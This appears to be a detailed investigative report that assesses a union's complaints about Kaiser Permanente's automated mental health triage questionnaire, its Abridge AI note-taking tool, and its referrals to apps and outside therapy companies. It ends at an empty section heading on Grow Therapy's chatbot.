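
NUHW gathered its results between 23 April and 8 June 2026. Each completed questionnaire showed a different level of severity. The complaint calls the people who completed them "enrollees" and refers to one as "the patient with moderate symptoms", but the testers appear to have chosen their answers to fit the severity bands, because the scores are neatly spaced.

| Date | Depression score | Anxiety score | What the system offered |
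|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | 1 | 1 | Stress management support, self-care apps or health education classes, with the option of contacting the local clinic |
| 1 June | 7 | 7 | Virtual therapy through Meru Health, or no appointment |
| 23 April | 14 | 13 | Virtual therapy through Meru Health, or no appointment |
| 5 June | 24 | 21 | Virtual therapy through Two Chairs, therapy at Kaiser, or no appointment |

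Meru Health and Two Chairs are outside companies. Kaiser's own therapists appeared as a bookable option only in the last run, when the tester scored 24 and 21, the highest scores the questionnaire allows. To get those scores, the tester had to answer "nearly every day" to all fifteen questions.

The mild and moderate runs produced the same offer, although the testers' scores were on opposite sides of the usual threshold of 10. The difference between a 9 and a 10, which troubles the union, would therefore probably not have changed the offer in these runs. A Kaiser therapist became available somewhere between depression and anxiety scores of 14 and 13 and scores of 24 and 21. NUHW did not test that gap, which includes everybody with moderately severe depression, so its runs don't show whether a patient with a depression score of 17 would have been offered Meru Health alone or a choice that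 included Kaiser.

The system ended the lowest run after the first page, without showing the tester the other eleven questions, so the scores of 1 for depression and 1 for anxiety come from only four answers. Clinicians often use these four questions alone as a very short screen, and stopping there when the answers are low spares people with few symptoms a longer form. But the union was wrong to treat the result as showing "minimal" depression and anxiety on the full scales. If the tester had reported every remaining symptom nearly every day, the totals would have been 19 and 16. Someone whose depression shows mainly as exhaustion, sleeplessness and poor concentration could therefore be given a list of apps without being asked about any of those symptoms.

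NUHW also wrote that the person in this run "was denied therapy". That overstates what happened, because the last line on the screen gave the member the option of contacting the local clinic. It is fairer to say that the system did not offer therapy and left the member to ask for it. The screens for the mild and moderate runs, as the union transcribed them, did not list the clinic as an option.

In the severe run, the tester received booking links with no indication of how soon an appointment would be. NUHW wrote that a patient this ill might need to be seen within 48 hours or go to an emergency room, and that it was unclear whether the tool ever recommends either. One run cannot settle that, but the tester's answers produced the highest possible scores, so if scores alone could trigger an urgent referral, this run should have done so.

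The first option in the severe run was Two Chairs, an outside company. This also appears to conflict with Kaiser's rules for telephone callers, which reserve the external provider network for people with mild to moderate symptoms. The union's complaint lists Two Chairs as part of that network. Two Chairs may have agreed with Kaiser to take sicker patients. If not, the online system was offering severely ill people a referral that telephone representatives are not supposed to make.

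### What the runs reveal about the software

The screenshots are good evidence that the recommendations are automatic. According to the union, the times at the top of the screens show each recommendation appearing within seconds of the last answer, too soon for a clinician to have read and considered the answers. The wording on the screens, "Based on your responses", also indicates that the recommendation comes from the answers.

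The recommendation very likely depends on the scores, since the offers moved from apps to therapy as the scores rose. How the program uses the scores is much less certain. The depression and anxiety scores rose together in every run, so it is impossible to know whether the program uses one of them, both, or their sum. A patient with severe anxiety and no depression might get any of the three offers. NUHW also tried each level only once, on different days, so Meru Health and Two Chairs could have appeared for some other reason, such as which company had appointments free that week.

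The runs provide no evidence that the program uses a trained model. A programmer could reproduce all four results with a short written rule that stops and offers self-care if the first page scores low, offers Meru Health up to a certain total score, and also offers a Kaiser therapist above that total. A trained model could produce the same screens, but there would be little reason to build one.

Kaiser's descriptions of e-visits also suggest that the questionnaire uses rules people edit by hand, rather than a model that has learned from past cases. TechTarget's *Patients favor asynchronous e-visits for common conditions* quotes Kaiser researchers, who define e-visits as questions asked "in a predetermined sequence". Kaiser says its staff regularly revise the "questionnaires and algorithms" to keep up with medical guidelines. Both descriptions are about e-visits in general, and Kaiser has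 not published the rule for anxiety and depression.

The four screenshots also don't show what happens to patients afterwards. NUHW wrote in its complaint that Kaiser's triage system puts thousands of members at serious risk each week, and elsewhere in it that the system endangers tens of thousands. It did not explain how it had reached these figures or trace anyone from an E-Visit to a bad outcome. The therapists' accounts are hard to connect to this tool. Melissa Stevens, a psychologist in a Kaiser chronic pain programme, told Romeo that patients she refers for psychiatric care sometimes end up in group classes when they need much more. The E-Visit does offer classes, among other things, to people with low scores. But Stevens was describing referrals she had made herself, and she blamed "whatever their filtering system is", so the E-Visit may not have been involved.

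### The question Kaiser left out

Kaiser's version of the PHQ-9 omits the ninth question, about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. The evidence supports NUHW's argument that the E-Visit fails to screen for suicide risk, but not its argument that Kaiser made the result less reliable by altering a validated questionnaire.

The eight-question version measures depression almost as well as the full one. Researchers have used this version, the PHQ-8, for years, especially in surveys where nobody would be available to respond to an answer about suicide. Yin Wu, Brooke Levis and colleagues compared the two versions in a meta-analysis published in *Psychological Medicine* in 2020. They pooled data on almost 17,000 people from 54 studies in which the participants had also had a diagnostic interview. Scores on the two versions were almost perfectly correlated (0.996). At the usual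 threshold of 10, the shorter version missed about two more of every hundred people with major depression and wrongly flagged slightly fewer people without it.

This is partly because most people answer "not at all" to the ninth question, so leaving it out doesn't change their total. For others, it can lower the score by three points at most. That could move someone from moderate to mild, but in the union's runs both bands led to the same offer.

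Wu and her colleagues tested how well the questionnaires identify people with depression. Their results do not show that a score can be used to choose between an app, an outside company and a Kaiser therapist. NUHW's objection to using the scores that way would apply equally to the full PHQ-9.

The omission matters a great deal for suicide risk. Clinicians read the answer to the ninth question separately because the total score is a poor guide to it. Two patients can both score 12 on the other eight questions even if one has thoughts of suicide every day and the other has none. Kaiser's system would give them the same recommendation and record nothing to distinguish them.

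The DMHC had already criticised Kaiser over suicide screening in a survey of its mental health services issued in February 2025. The department wrote that professional standards require a suicide risk screening or assessment for every patient "during triage, intake, and as indicated thereafter", and found that Kaiser had failed to show enough oversight to ensure this. In a footnote, it cited the Joint Commission, which accredits health care organisations and requires a validated screening tool, followed by a fuller assessment if the patient reports thoughts of suicide. The commission lists the PHQ-9 as an example of such a tool, but the questionnaire can hardly serve that purpose without its ninth question.

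The National Union of Healthcare Workers described the department's finding as the "precise violation" it was reporting, but the finding concerned Kaiser's oversight of suicide screening in general, and the passages the union quoted did not mention the E-Visit. If the E-Visit counts as triage, those passages still make it hard for Kaiser to argue that it could leave suicide screening until the first appointment.

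There is a reasonable case for leaving a question about suicidal thoughts out of a form that nobody reads straight away. A patient who reports such thoughts may expect a response, and silence could be worse than not having been asked. Kaiser directs these patients to phone instead before they begin the questionnaire. But the program could respond to that one answer without a clinician's help, by stopping the questionnaire at once, displaying a crisis line and connecting the patient to the licensed clinicians at Kaiser's Regional Triage Center.

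The warning on the opening page is a weak substitute for the ninth question because a patient can skim it, or decide that passing thoughts of being better off dead are not what Kaiser means by thoughts of self-harm. The ninth question asks about both kinds of thoughts and how often they occur. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, the therapist on the union's bargaining committee, told CalMatters that depressed people commonly play down their symptoms. They might do so on the ninth question too, but they would at least have to answer it.

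### Whether a professional reads the answers

In *Simple online e-visits growing in use among Kaiser Permanente patients*, which NUHW dates to 2 December 2025, the Kaiser Permanente Division of Research wrote that the "answers are reviewed by a health care professional" and that the member gets a secure message within four hours, usually sooner. Kaiser Permanente repeated this in *E-visits gain popularity*, published in January 2026. The union compared these statements with its timestamps and concluded that Kaiser's account was untrue.

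There is a contradiction only if the article covers the anxiety and depression questionnaire, and the evidence on that is mixed. The article's description is worded to apply to any e-visit. Kaiser said that e-visits were available for about 30 health concerns and did not make an exception for mental health. Members find the anxiety and depression version in the same list as the others. They read in its introduction that they are giving information to their doctor, which an ordinary reader would take to mean that somebody reads it.

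But the article was publicising a study by Lieu, Huang and colleagues of 73,560 first visits in 2024 for urinary tract infections, seasonal allergies, acne and international travel advice. They described the e-visits they studied as "physician-managed". After an e-visit, between 0.1% and 6.5% of patients, depending on the condition, had another visit for the same problem within seven days. Those results are encouraging for acne, but they don't show how well e-visits work for depression, which rarely resolves in a single exchange of messages.

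Doctors take part in Kaiser's e-visits for physical complaints. When Kaiser offered five of these e-visits in 2019, a primary care physician read each submission and replied within two hours with a personal message and any prescription, according to *Patient e-Visit Use and Outcomes for Common Symptoms*. In more recent ones, according to TechTarget, algorithms decide whether the patient needs to be seen in person, and a physician then diagnoses and treats those who do not. In the union's test runs, the anxiety and depression version only sorted patients and gave them a referral, leaving any diagnosis to whoever saw them next.

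Kaiser has openly described that sorting function in *Access to mental health and wellness support*, a page for members in Colorado. There it presents the mental health e-visit as a short set of questions that helps Kaiser direct members to suitable services. It does not promise that a clinician will reply.

A page on Kaiser's Georgia website is more specific and names anxiety as a reason for an e-visit. Kaiser Permanente (2026) wrote that people with minor conditions get online resources right away, and that a doctor or nurse will usually email within a few hours if the condition is more serious or the patient needs more personal care. Kaiser dated the page 30 July 2026, ten days after the union's complaint. However, Kaiser had described e-visits in much the same way during the COVID-19 pandemic, so immediate advice was not a new feature.

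The union's test with the lowest symptom scores fits the Georgia description well, since the tester immediately got links to apps and classes. The severe test does not, because even a tester who reported every symptom nearly every day could immediately choose a therapist to book, instead of getting a message from a doctor or nurse. Northern California's process may differ from Georgia's.

A clinician may still read the answers later. NUHW did not report whether any of the four testers received a message in the hours after finishing the questionnaire. Union members told CalMatters that they had seen no evidence of clinicians reviewing answers in real time "or at all", but a therapist would not necessarily know what another department does with the answers. A later review could catch a patient whom the program had misdirected, but the program would still have made the original recommendation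 without a clinician, and the patient might already have booked with an outside company or given up.

Kaiser's December article therefore either was wrong about this questionnaire or did not apply to it. If it did not apply, Kaiser could have said so in July, when reporters compared the four-hour statement with the union's screenshots, but its published answers focused on other points.

### Kaiser's reply and the number on the screen

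Kaiser's fullest response appears in *Kaiser faces complaint over automated behavioral health triage system* (Becker's Behavioral Health). Kaiser said that the tool does not use AI to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions or determine whether care is medically necessary, and that licensed professionals make the clinical decisions. It also said that therapists and NUHW representatives gave input while it was developing the tool. Lena Howland, a Kaiser spokesperson, described the E-Visit to CalMatters as "an additional path to getting care—not the only path" but gave no further details about the technology.

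Kaiser's denial about AI may well be accurate, since a simple scoring rule would explain everything the union found. But that denial, made in July, ruled out AI only for certain purposes, while a spokesperson said the screening software in Southern California used no AI at all. NUHW's president, Sophia Mendoza, told Becker's Behavioral Health that "whether or not it technically employs AI", the tool uses algorithms in place of therapists' judgment. This claim is more careful than the one in the union's March strike notice, and the screenshots support it much better.

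Kaiser's statement that professionals make the clinical decisions is harder to assess. It could mean that clinicians helped to write the rule, which would be a real safeguard but not the same as having a clinician consider each patient. It could also mean that Kaiser does not regard the recommendation as a clinical decision, because a therapist will assess the patient at the first appointment. That argument is weakest for people with low scores, who are offered apps and classes and may never have a first appointment.

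If the claim about input from NUHW's representatives is true, some people on the union's side knew about the questionnaire before the complaint. The complaint calls the system "newly implemented", although Kaiser had been using it for about two and a half years. But the representatives could have commented on the questions without learning how a program turns the answers into a referral, which Mendoza said Kaiser had refused to disclose.

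Kaiser has the stronger case that patients don't have to use the questionnaire. The National Union of Healthcare Workers wrote in one sentence that the system "requires" members to complete it and in the next that Kaiser encourages them to. The union's own evidence shows that members can telephone or walk into a clinic. Still, people who are unwell tend to choose the most obvious option. Marcucci-Morris told Romeo that primary care doctors used to refer patients directly, and the patients were then contacted to arrange an appointment, whereas "now the onus is on the patients". Somebody with moderate depression who wanted to see a Kaiser therapist would have to notice that there were alternatives to the recommended option and make a call.

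Kaiser says it has made that easy. In a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health*, it said every screen of the E-Visit shows a number patients can call at any time "to talk to a live person". It did not say whether that person is a clinician. In the same statement, Kaiser defended its use of clerical staff to make appointments, saying they are trained to pass emergencies to clinical staff.

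The opening page of the E-Visit directs people with thoughts of self-harm to their local clinic, so those who call the number would presumably reach the unlicensed clerical staff on Kaiser's central line. These staff have to transfer anyone who mentions such thoughts, so a patient who follows Kaiser's instructions can reach a qualified person in two steps. However, the process could miss a patient who has recently attempted suicide but would answer no to a question about the last five days. The E-Visit has no question that would identify such a patient, and the telephone script has already failed to identify one.

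### The earlier dispute over self-assessment scores

The two sides had argued about patients' questionnaire scores before, in a case about ending treatment. In April 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Kaiser accused of violations months after state fine on mental healthcare* reported on NUHW's complaint to the DMHC earlier that year about Rula Health, an outside network of therapists who treat Kaiser members by video. Rula regularly reviewed whether its patients still needed therapy. The union alleged that Kaiser had directed Rula to use "illegal criteria" and that documents showed Rula relying on patients' answers about their own symptoms. California requires health plans to use criteria developed by professional groups.

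Jaklynn Fuentes-Soto, a 25-year-old student from Chino with major depressive disorder, told the newspaper that her sessions with a Rula therapist were about to stop unless she paid for them herself, although the therapist thought she should continue. The article did not establish that a questionnaire score was the reason her sessions were ending.

Kaiser replied that it did not limit the number of sessions and that providers decided with their patients how much therapy was needed. Kaiser said self-assessment tools may be one way of gathering information "but are never the only factor". Rula also said that its therapists made all clinical decisions with their patients. The DMHC said its enforcement office was looking into the matter. In its 2023 settlement with Kaiser, the department had already noted patient records that contained self-assessment scores but no sign of the guidelines the law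 requires.

The original allegation was that people were giving too much weight to a score, and nothing in the newspaper's account suggests that software was making these decisions. In July 2026, however, Becker's Behavioral Health described the case as a complaint about "automated" reviews.

In February 2026, Kaiser acknowledged in its settlement with the U.S. Department of Labor that weak monitoring might have let providers rely on such scores, which made its claim of "never" harder to defend. The evidence in that case was older than the statement about Rula, so Kaiser could have changed its practice in between.

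The statement was also about whether patients should continue in therapy, and Kaiser has not said whether it applies to people seeking care for the first time. The E-Visit may use a member's medical record as well as the answers, since the member is logged in. But Kaiser tells patients only that the recommendation is based on their responses, and the scores alone could explain every offer in the union's four runs.

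## Recording therapy sessions to write clinical notes

In its strike notice of March 2026, NUHW also objected to "a program that records therapy sessions". The program is Abridge, from a company of the same name, which Kaiser offers to clinicians to help them spend less time writing notes. Kaiser denies that its triage software is AI but describes Abridge as generative AI, meaning a trained model that writes text. The dispute over Abridge is about what happens to the recordings and how freely patients and therapists can refuse to make them.

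### From the conversation to the medical record

Kaiser Permanente (2024) announced on 14 August 2024 that Abridge was available to doctors and other clinicians at its 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices. The announcement did not mention mental health. The rollout began with family medicine, internal medicine and some specialties, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why Kaiser Permanente went all in on generative AI*.

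Kaiser does not seem to have announced when therapists got the tool. Its mental health doctors, presumably psychiatrists, were using AI note-taking by the end of 2024. KQED reported in December 2025 that Kaiser used AI to take notes and write summaries in mental health care. Some therapists were using Abridge by February 2026, according to a Los Angeles Times story that GovTech republished as *Unions Urge Guardrails as AI Expands in Mental Health and Medical Care*.

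The clinician records the conversation, usually on a phone, and is supposed to ask the patient's permission first. Abridge transcribes the recording and drafts a clinical note from the transcript. The clinician checks and edits the draft before adding it to the patient's medical record, where it stays like any other note. Kaiser told the Los Angeles Times that it encrypts the recordings and transcripts and permanently deletes them within 14 days.

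Kaiser has not always been so specific. Greene wrote in *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation*, an article for Kaiser's doctors' organisation, that the audio recording "is not maintained", which readers could take to mean that Kaiser deletes it immediately. Kaiser spokesperson Vincent Staupe would say only that documentation is kept for "a limited period", according to Proof News' *Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists*.

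Lisa Whelan, a clinical social worker in a Kaiser pain clinic in San Jose, told Proof News that Abridge's drafts are "pretty darn good". She likes being able to check the transcripts when she finishes her notes at the end of a busy day. But she wants the recordings destroyed as soon as she has completed the note, because storing them longer leaves more time for a breach.

### Kaiser's evaluations

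Kaiser has published two large evaluations of AI note-taking. Greene describes one, a ten-week pilot of the software that Kaiser later adopted nationally. Kaiser Permanente Division of Research's *AI-assisted notetaking gains steady support from Kaiser Permanente physicians* summarises the other, which covers roughly the first year of AI note-taking in Northern California. The American Medical Association's *AI scribes save 15,000 hours* gives the total time saved.

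| | Pilot, early 2024 | Northern California, October 2023 to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | More than 1,000 physicians | 7,260 physicians |
| Appointments | 63,000 | 2,576,627 |
| Main measure | Physicians' ratings of the draft notes | Time spent on documentation |
| Main result | 78% of ratings were four or five stars out of five; 7% were one or two | An estimated 15,791 hours saved |

Both evaluations were of physicians, so neither shows how well the tool works for the psychologists and social workers NUHW represents. Mental health doctors were among the most likely to use the software in Northern California, but a psychiatrist's appointment may be a short medication review, with much less to record than an hour of therapy. The researchers surveyed only doctors in adult and family medicine and got 102 responses. They concluded that different specialties needed further study, according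 to Permanente Medicine's *AI scribes save physicians time, improve patient interactions and work satisfaction*.

The time saved averaged about 22 seconds per appointment, but it varied widely among users. A third of the users accounted for 89% of the uses, and the heaviest users saved two and a half times as much time per note as lighter users. Doctors who adopted the tool had tended to spend more time on notes beforehand, so others might gain less from it.

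The pilot's ratings cover only 14% of the appointments, and doctors chose which drafts to rate. In a separate questionnaire with 1,252 responses, doctors gave the notes an average of 4.35 out of 5, with thoroughness scoring lowest. A minority reported correcting errors where the software had confused the speakers, left out information or made wrong assumptions. Confusing the speakers could be a particular problem in family or couples therapy. Kaiser's researchers also gave 35 transcripts from a 2023 pilot an average score of 48 out of 50 and found few invented details, but that pilot used another company's product.

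Studies outside Kaiser have also found modest time savings. *Ambient scribe in general practice*, in which observers timed the doctors, found that documentation took 42.7 seconds less per consultation, but consultations stayed the same length overall. Results differ considerably between organisations, according to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*. Clinicians may value the relief more than the time saved. In a study by Olson and colleagues, cited in *Large Language Models in Surgery*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days of starting to use such tools.

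### Therapists and psychiatrists in other studies

The closest evidence on therapists comes from Talkspace, an online therapy company that built its own note-taking tool. *AI-Powered Documentation for Mental Health Providers* (McCrudden, Swirbul and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,528 Talkspace therapists for about a year. In a typical week, 94% of the full-time therapists used the tool, and about 98% of ratings from full-time and hourly therapists were positive. The researchers work for Talkspace, and therapists rated only 6.5% of the notes. Still, the therapists could have kept writing their own notes, and most kept using the tool.

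Talkspace requires therapists to make at least one edit before submitting a note. On average, the submitted notes were 93% similar to the drafts. McCrudden and colleagues took this as a sign that the drafts needed little correction. It could also mean that some therapists made a minimal edit without checking the draft carefully. If so, the human review that Kaiser also relies on would be a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

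In a simulation in Dubai, eight psychiatrists interviewed actors playing patients, with and without an AI note-taker (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026, *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*). The actors reported more eye contact when the psychiatrists did not have to type. One, whose character had obsessive-compulsive disorder, said the psychiatrist noticed her picking at her dress straight away when the software was taking the notes, but was slower to notice when typing.

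The software also described a patient's mood as "euphoric" when it was not, a mistake that matters more in psychiatry than in most of medicine because another clinician could read the word as a sign of mania. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found that drafts often missed non-verbal cues. A therapist who notices that a patient speaks slowly or avoids eye contact would have to add this to the draft, and may forget to if the draft looks complete.

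### Privacy and what patients are willing to say

A therapist's note may be only a few sentences about the patient's progress. Linda Michaels, a psychologist who co-founded the Psychotherapy Action Network, told Proof News that a transcript of the whole exchange gives technology companies a new way to see into people's private lives. Even if Kaiser deletes the recording after two weeks, it is a detailed record that would not otherwise have existed.

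A record of a therapy session could do unusual harm if it leaked. Nicole Alvarez, a technology policy analyst at the Center for American Progress, said people could use mental health information against patients in disputes over child custody, immigration or security clearances, according to The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026). Jess Metzinger, an associate clinical social worker at Kaiser in Walnut Creek, asked whether "five minutes of my time" was worth the risk of a breach. None of the therapists alleged that Kaiser's recordings had leaked.

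Therapists also worry that patients will hold back. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, the union negotiator, does not use Abridge and said she would not want a recording of her own trauma or family arguments, according to KQED's *Is AI Coming for Your Therapist's Job?*. Her concern is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it on Kaiser's therapy patients. In Kaiser's survey of 118 patients after medical visits, two-thirds were comfortable with the technology and 8% felt some discomfort. The survey did not include people who had refused the recording, and it is weak evidence of how patients would feel when discussing abuse or suicidal thoughts. The Dubai actors found their psychiatrists more attentive, but they were not revealing secrets of their own.

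Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, has concerns about AI in therapy but told KQED that it should relieve clinicians of note-taking, and that this does not have to be "overly privacy invading".

### Consent and pressure to use the tool

Kaiser says that it does not record anyone "without their knowledge and consent" and that Abridge is optional for patients and clinicians. Critics say that patients are agreeing without enough information. Several clinicians told The Markup that the consent process does not cover where Kaiser stores the recordings, how long it keeps them, or who can access them, partly because Kaiser has not told clinicians these details.

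Marcucci-Morris said that when she and other union negotiators asked about privacy safeguards, managers told them, in effect, that Kaiser complied with the law and that technology was not their job. Ligia Pacheco, a psychiatric social worker in Southern California, said Kaiser had also refused her requests for an explanation. She said a supervisor told a colleague who raised concerns that it was "unprofessional" to share personal beliefs about AI at work. These are the therapists' recollections, and two of the accounts come from people involved in the union's bargaining or in conflict with management over the tool. But CalMatters also reported that workers said Kaiser would not disclose how it uses or shares the data.

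Kaiser has since answered some of these questions through reporters. It gave the 14-day limit in February 2026 and again in June, and said its data processing met federal health privacy rules. It did not say who can open a recording during the 14 days. CPCMG, another medical group that uses the same software, publishes more for its patients. Its page *Ambient Documentation (Abridge)* gives a 30-day limit and explains what the group keeps, how it uses the data and how to decline. Kaiser could presumably give its therapists a similar page without revealing sensitive security details.

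A patient may also find it awkward to refuse. Pacheco said that at one of her own appointments, a Kaiser doctor told her the software would be on instead of asking her permission. When she objected, the doctor stopped the recording but seemed uncomfortable, and Pacheco later changed doctors. Marcucci-Morris said that Kaiser trains clinicians to explain to patients how the tool reduces clinicians' burnout and gives them more time with their families, which can make a patient feel guilty about saying no.

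She made a similar complaint on behalf of therapists. As a union steward, she represents colleagues whom managers are investigating for late notes, and she said managers often recommend Abridge as a way to catch up and avoid further discipline. A therapist in that position might feel unable to decline, even though the recommendation is not an order. According to the union, close to half of Kaiser's mental health professionals in Northern California said they were uncomfortable with the introduction of AI tools, including Abridge. The number of people asked was not given with that figure.

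Patients of other health systems have sued over the use of Abridge. A proposed class action accuses Sharp HealthCare in San Diego of secretly recording patients and falsely documenting their consent (de Marco, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, 2025). Sharp said it does not use AI tools during therapy sessions. A similar suit from April 2026 targets Sutter Health and MemorialCare (TechTarget, *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*, 2026). Kaiser is not a defendant in either case.

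In August 2026, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required clear disclosure and a patient's affirmative consent before AI could record or transcribe therapy (Becker's Behavioral Health, *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor's desk*). The governor vetoed it on 30 September (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026).

### Training, monitoring and caseloads

Abridge is the clearest example of AI in the dispute, but it gives little support to the union's claim that AI is replacing therapists. The therapist still conducts the session, decides on treatment and corrects the note. The software does part of the paperwork, which fits Kaiser's description of AI as support. The therapists' larger fears are about what Kaiser might do with the recordings or with the time the software saves.

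One fear is that companies will use therapy sessions to train AI. Outside Kaiser, Talkspace used de-identified therapy transcripts to develop its note-taking tool. Proof News reported that Abridge's general privacy policy allows it to develop products from conversations after removing identifying details. Staupe said that Abridge does not train its models on Kaiser patients' data, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing the contract. Kaiser's venture capital arm has invested in Abridge, so Kaiser has a financial interest in its success, although Kaiser says it keeps investment decisions separate from its other decisions. No published evidence shows that Kaiser or Abridge has trained a model on Kaiser's therapy sessions.

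None of the sources shows that Kaiser uses the recordings to monitor therapists. Kaiser did test software in 2024 that rated the empathy and tone of nurses in its call centres, according to nurses quoted in The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026). The test ended that November, and union representatives heard that managers might bring it back. The test involved telephone calls, and the nurses did not connect it with Abridge.

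Therapists also expect Kaiser to use the time savings to give them more patients. April Dembosky, who covers health for KQED, said Kaiser was excited about the software because it would free clinicians to see more patients in a day. In its announcements, Kaiser instead emphasises giving each patient more attention. The union says that in bargaining Kaiser wanted to reverse scheduling rules that give therapists time to prepare and answer messages. There is no evidence that Kaiser used Abridge to justify this.

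If Kaiser used the time saved for more appointments, it could treat the same number of patients with fewer therapists, even though the software doesn't interact with patients. At Metzinger's figure of five minutes saved per note, a therapist with six sessions a day would save half an hour, which is less than one session. After Talkspace introduced its tool, full-time therapists went from 15.5 to 16.5 sessions a week and from 18.0 to 19.4 clients, with no significant change in working hours. McCrudden and colleagues could not attribute the increases to the tool, and their comparison with earlier years suggested that caseloads may have been growing anyway.

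## Chatbots, self-care apps and outside therapy companies

In NUHW's March 2026 strike notice, Sacramento therapist Raul Figueroa said that Kaiser "increasingly wants its patients to rely on chatbots". KQED reported that experts at the San Francisco hearing in July said Kaiser's contract proposals could let it freely send patients to companies that use chatbots, and that Kaiser denied this. The strike notice did not name a chatbot, and KQED did not report which companies the experts meant.

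Figueroa was talking about Kaiser's intentions, and the experts were talking about what a future contract would permit. Neither he nor they alleged in these statements that a Kaiser patient has already had therapy from a chatbot. Kaiser's current offerings are easier to check, because Kaiser and several of the companies describe their services publicly.

A chatbot is a program that composes its own replies to what a person types or says. Video calls with a therapist and apps that play recorded meditations also replace a clinic visit with a screen, but neither is a chatbot. Some of these services add to the confusion by using the word "chat" for text messages between a patient and a human.

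### Calm and Headspace

Kaiser Permanente's *Self-care apps for your everyday life* lists two apps, Calm and Headspace. Calm has guided meditations, bedtime stories and music. Headspace has a similar library and adds coaching by text message. Kaiser listed the same two apps in a March 2025 flyer. Both are free to members, but they are not part of the insurance benefits, and Kaiser does not guarantee that they will remain available.

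Headspace's coaches are people, not robots, according to the company's *Frequently asked questions* for Kaiser members. Adults can text a coach at any hour for 90 days a year. Coaches have a graduate degree in psychology or a related field, a coaching certification, or both, and they work on present goals such as sleeping better or coping with stress.

A coach who thinks a member needs clinical care gives them the contact details for their regional medical centre. Headspace also provides therapy and psychiatry to Kaiser members in Northern California, but only if Kaiser has assessed their needs and referred them. If the E-Visit sent a member to the app and they turned out to need a therapist, they would therefore have to contact Kaiser again.

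Headspace introduced a chatbot called Ebb in October 2024. The company said Ebb was trained in motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change. Ebb guides users as they reflect on their feelings and suggests meditations and other material from the app. Headspace added a voice mode in December 2025.

Headspace has made Ebb a larger part of the service it sells to employers. Headspace (2025) described a care model that uses clinical questionnaires and "AI-driven insights" to assess how severe a person's needs are, then supports them through Ebb, recorded content, a coach or a therapist. Using this model at Kaiser would be much closer to what NUHW fears, but nobody has produced evidence that Kaiser bought it.

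It is unclear whether Kaiser members can use Ebb. Headspace's *Who can use Ebb* says that adults who get the app through an employer or healthcare provider may have Ebb, depending on the organisation. It also says the company is still exploring how to bring Ebb to people who get the app through employers and health plans. These statements are hard to reconcile, and one may be out of date.

Headspace's pages for Kaiser members describe the coaching and the library in detail, but neither those pages nor Kaiser's own list of apps mentions Ebb. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that members don't have it, since companies usually advertise such features.

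Whether Headspace has switched Ebb on for Kaiser members matters because the E-Visit offers self-care apps to people with the lowest scores. If it has, someone who asked Kaiser for help with anxiety could be talking to a chatbot a few minutes later without having spoken to anyone. This is the most plausible way for a Kaiser patient to reach a chatbot today. In its complaint about the E-Visit, the National Union of Healthcare Workers noted that the tester was offered apps but did not describe what they contained.

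### Therapists at Meru Health and Two Chairs

The E-Visit offers people with higher scores an appointment with Meru Health or Two Chairs. NUHW named three more outside companies, AbleTo, Grow Therapy and Little Otter, as places where telephone representatives send callers. Human therapists provide the treatment at the three companies whose services are best documented:

| Company | Who treats the patient | How they meet |
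|---|---|---|
| Meru Health | A licensed therapist | Up to four video sessions in 12 weeks, with text messages and app exercises in between |
| Two Chairs | One of the company's own therapists | By video or in person |
| Grow Therapy | A therapist the member chooses | By video or in person |

NUHW listed AbleTo and Little Otter without describing how they work, and offered no evidence that either uses AI with patients.

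Meru is the easiest of these to mistake for a chatbot, because its patients do so much of the programme in an app. It advertises "unlimited, asynchronous chat", meaning the patient writes a message and the therapist answers later. Stanford's *Meru Health* describes a version for the university's postdoctoral researchers that has a single video call followed by daily text messages from the therapist. Meru uses a questionnaire at registration to help pair people with a therapist. Kaiser also promised the testers "virtual therapy services with a mental health therapist" on its E-Visit screen, so a patient who got only automated replies would not be getting what Kaiser had offered.

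Kaiser's therapists have a better-supported complaint that Meru provides too little therapy. "It's not weekly therapy," Ilana Marcucci-Morris told Romeo. She said many of her patients had come back after three or four weeks in worse shape than when they started, and others had completed all 12 weeks and were more depressed. She mainly sees the people for whom Meru failed, so her experience can't show how often it works. Kaiser workers also told Romeo that such apps and programmes were valuable for some patients.

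PHTI (2025), a non-profit institute that evaluates digital health products, advised employers and insurers to guide people with milder symptoms towards cheaper digital content, "to avoid overuse of therapy services", and to use therapy for more acute episodes. This advice supports offering an app to the tester who reported almost no symptoms, but it is weaker support for offering only Meru to the tester with moderate depression and anxiety.

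Two Chairs uses an algorithm to help choose a patient's therapist. HIT Consultant (2024) reported that the company combines a 300-variable algorithm with a "matching consult" led by a licensed clinician, but did not specify whether the algorithm is a trained model or a formula. According to Two Chairs' *Frequently Asked Questions*, the clinician meets the patient for 45 minutes and uses both the conversation and the patient's profile to make the match.

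Two Chairs' policies for Kaiser's Northern California patients include rules for these matching appointments, so those patients evidently have them too. The E-Visit can refer a patient to Two Chairs without involving a clinician, but the company then gives that patient a clinical conversation at least three times as long as Kaiser's old triage calls. The appointment could catch some of the E-Visit's mistakes, but only for patients who book and attend it.

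Two Chairs also uses AI to write notes, through a program called Upheal that works much like Abridge. The company says in *About Clinical AI Scribe Tools* (2026) that it never uses AI to make decisions about care. For Kaiser's patients, both the client and the therapist must consent to the recording. Two Chairs deletes the audio once the transcript is finished and the transcript once the note is finished, whereas Kaiser allows up to 14 days for deletion with Abridge. A patient whom Kaiser sends to Two Chairs may therefore have better privacy protection in this respect than one who stays at Kaiser.

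### Grow Therapy's chatbot and the Kaiser exclusion

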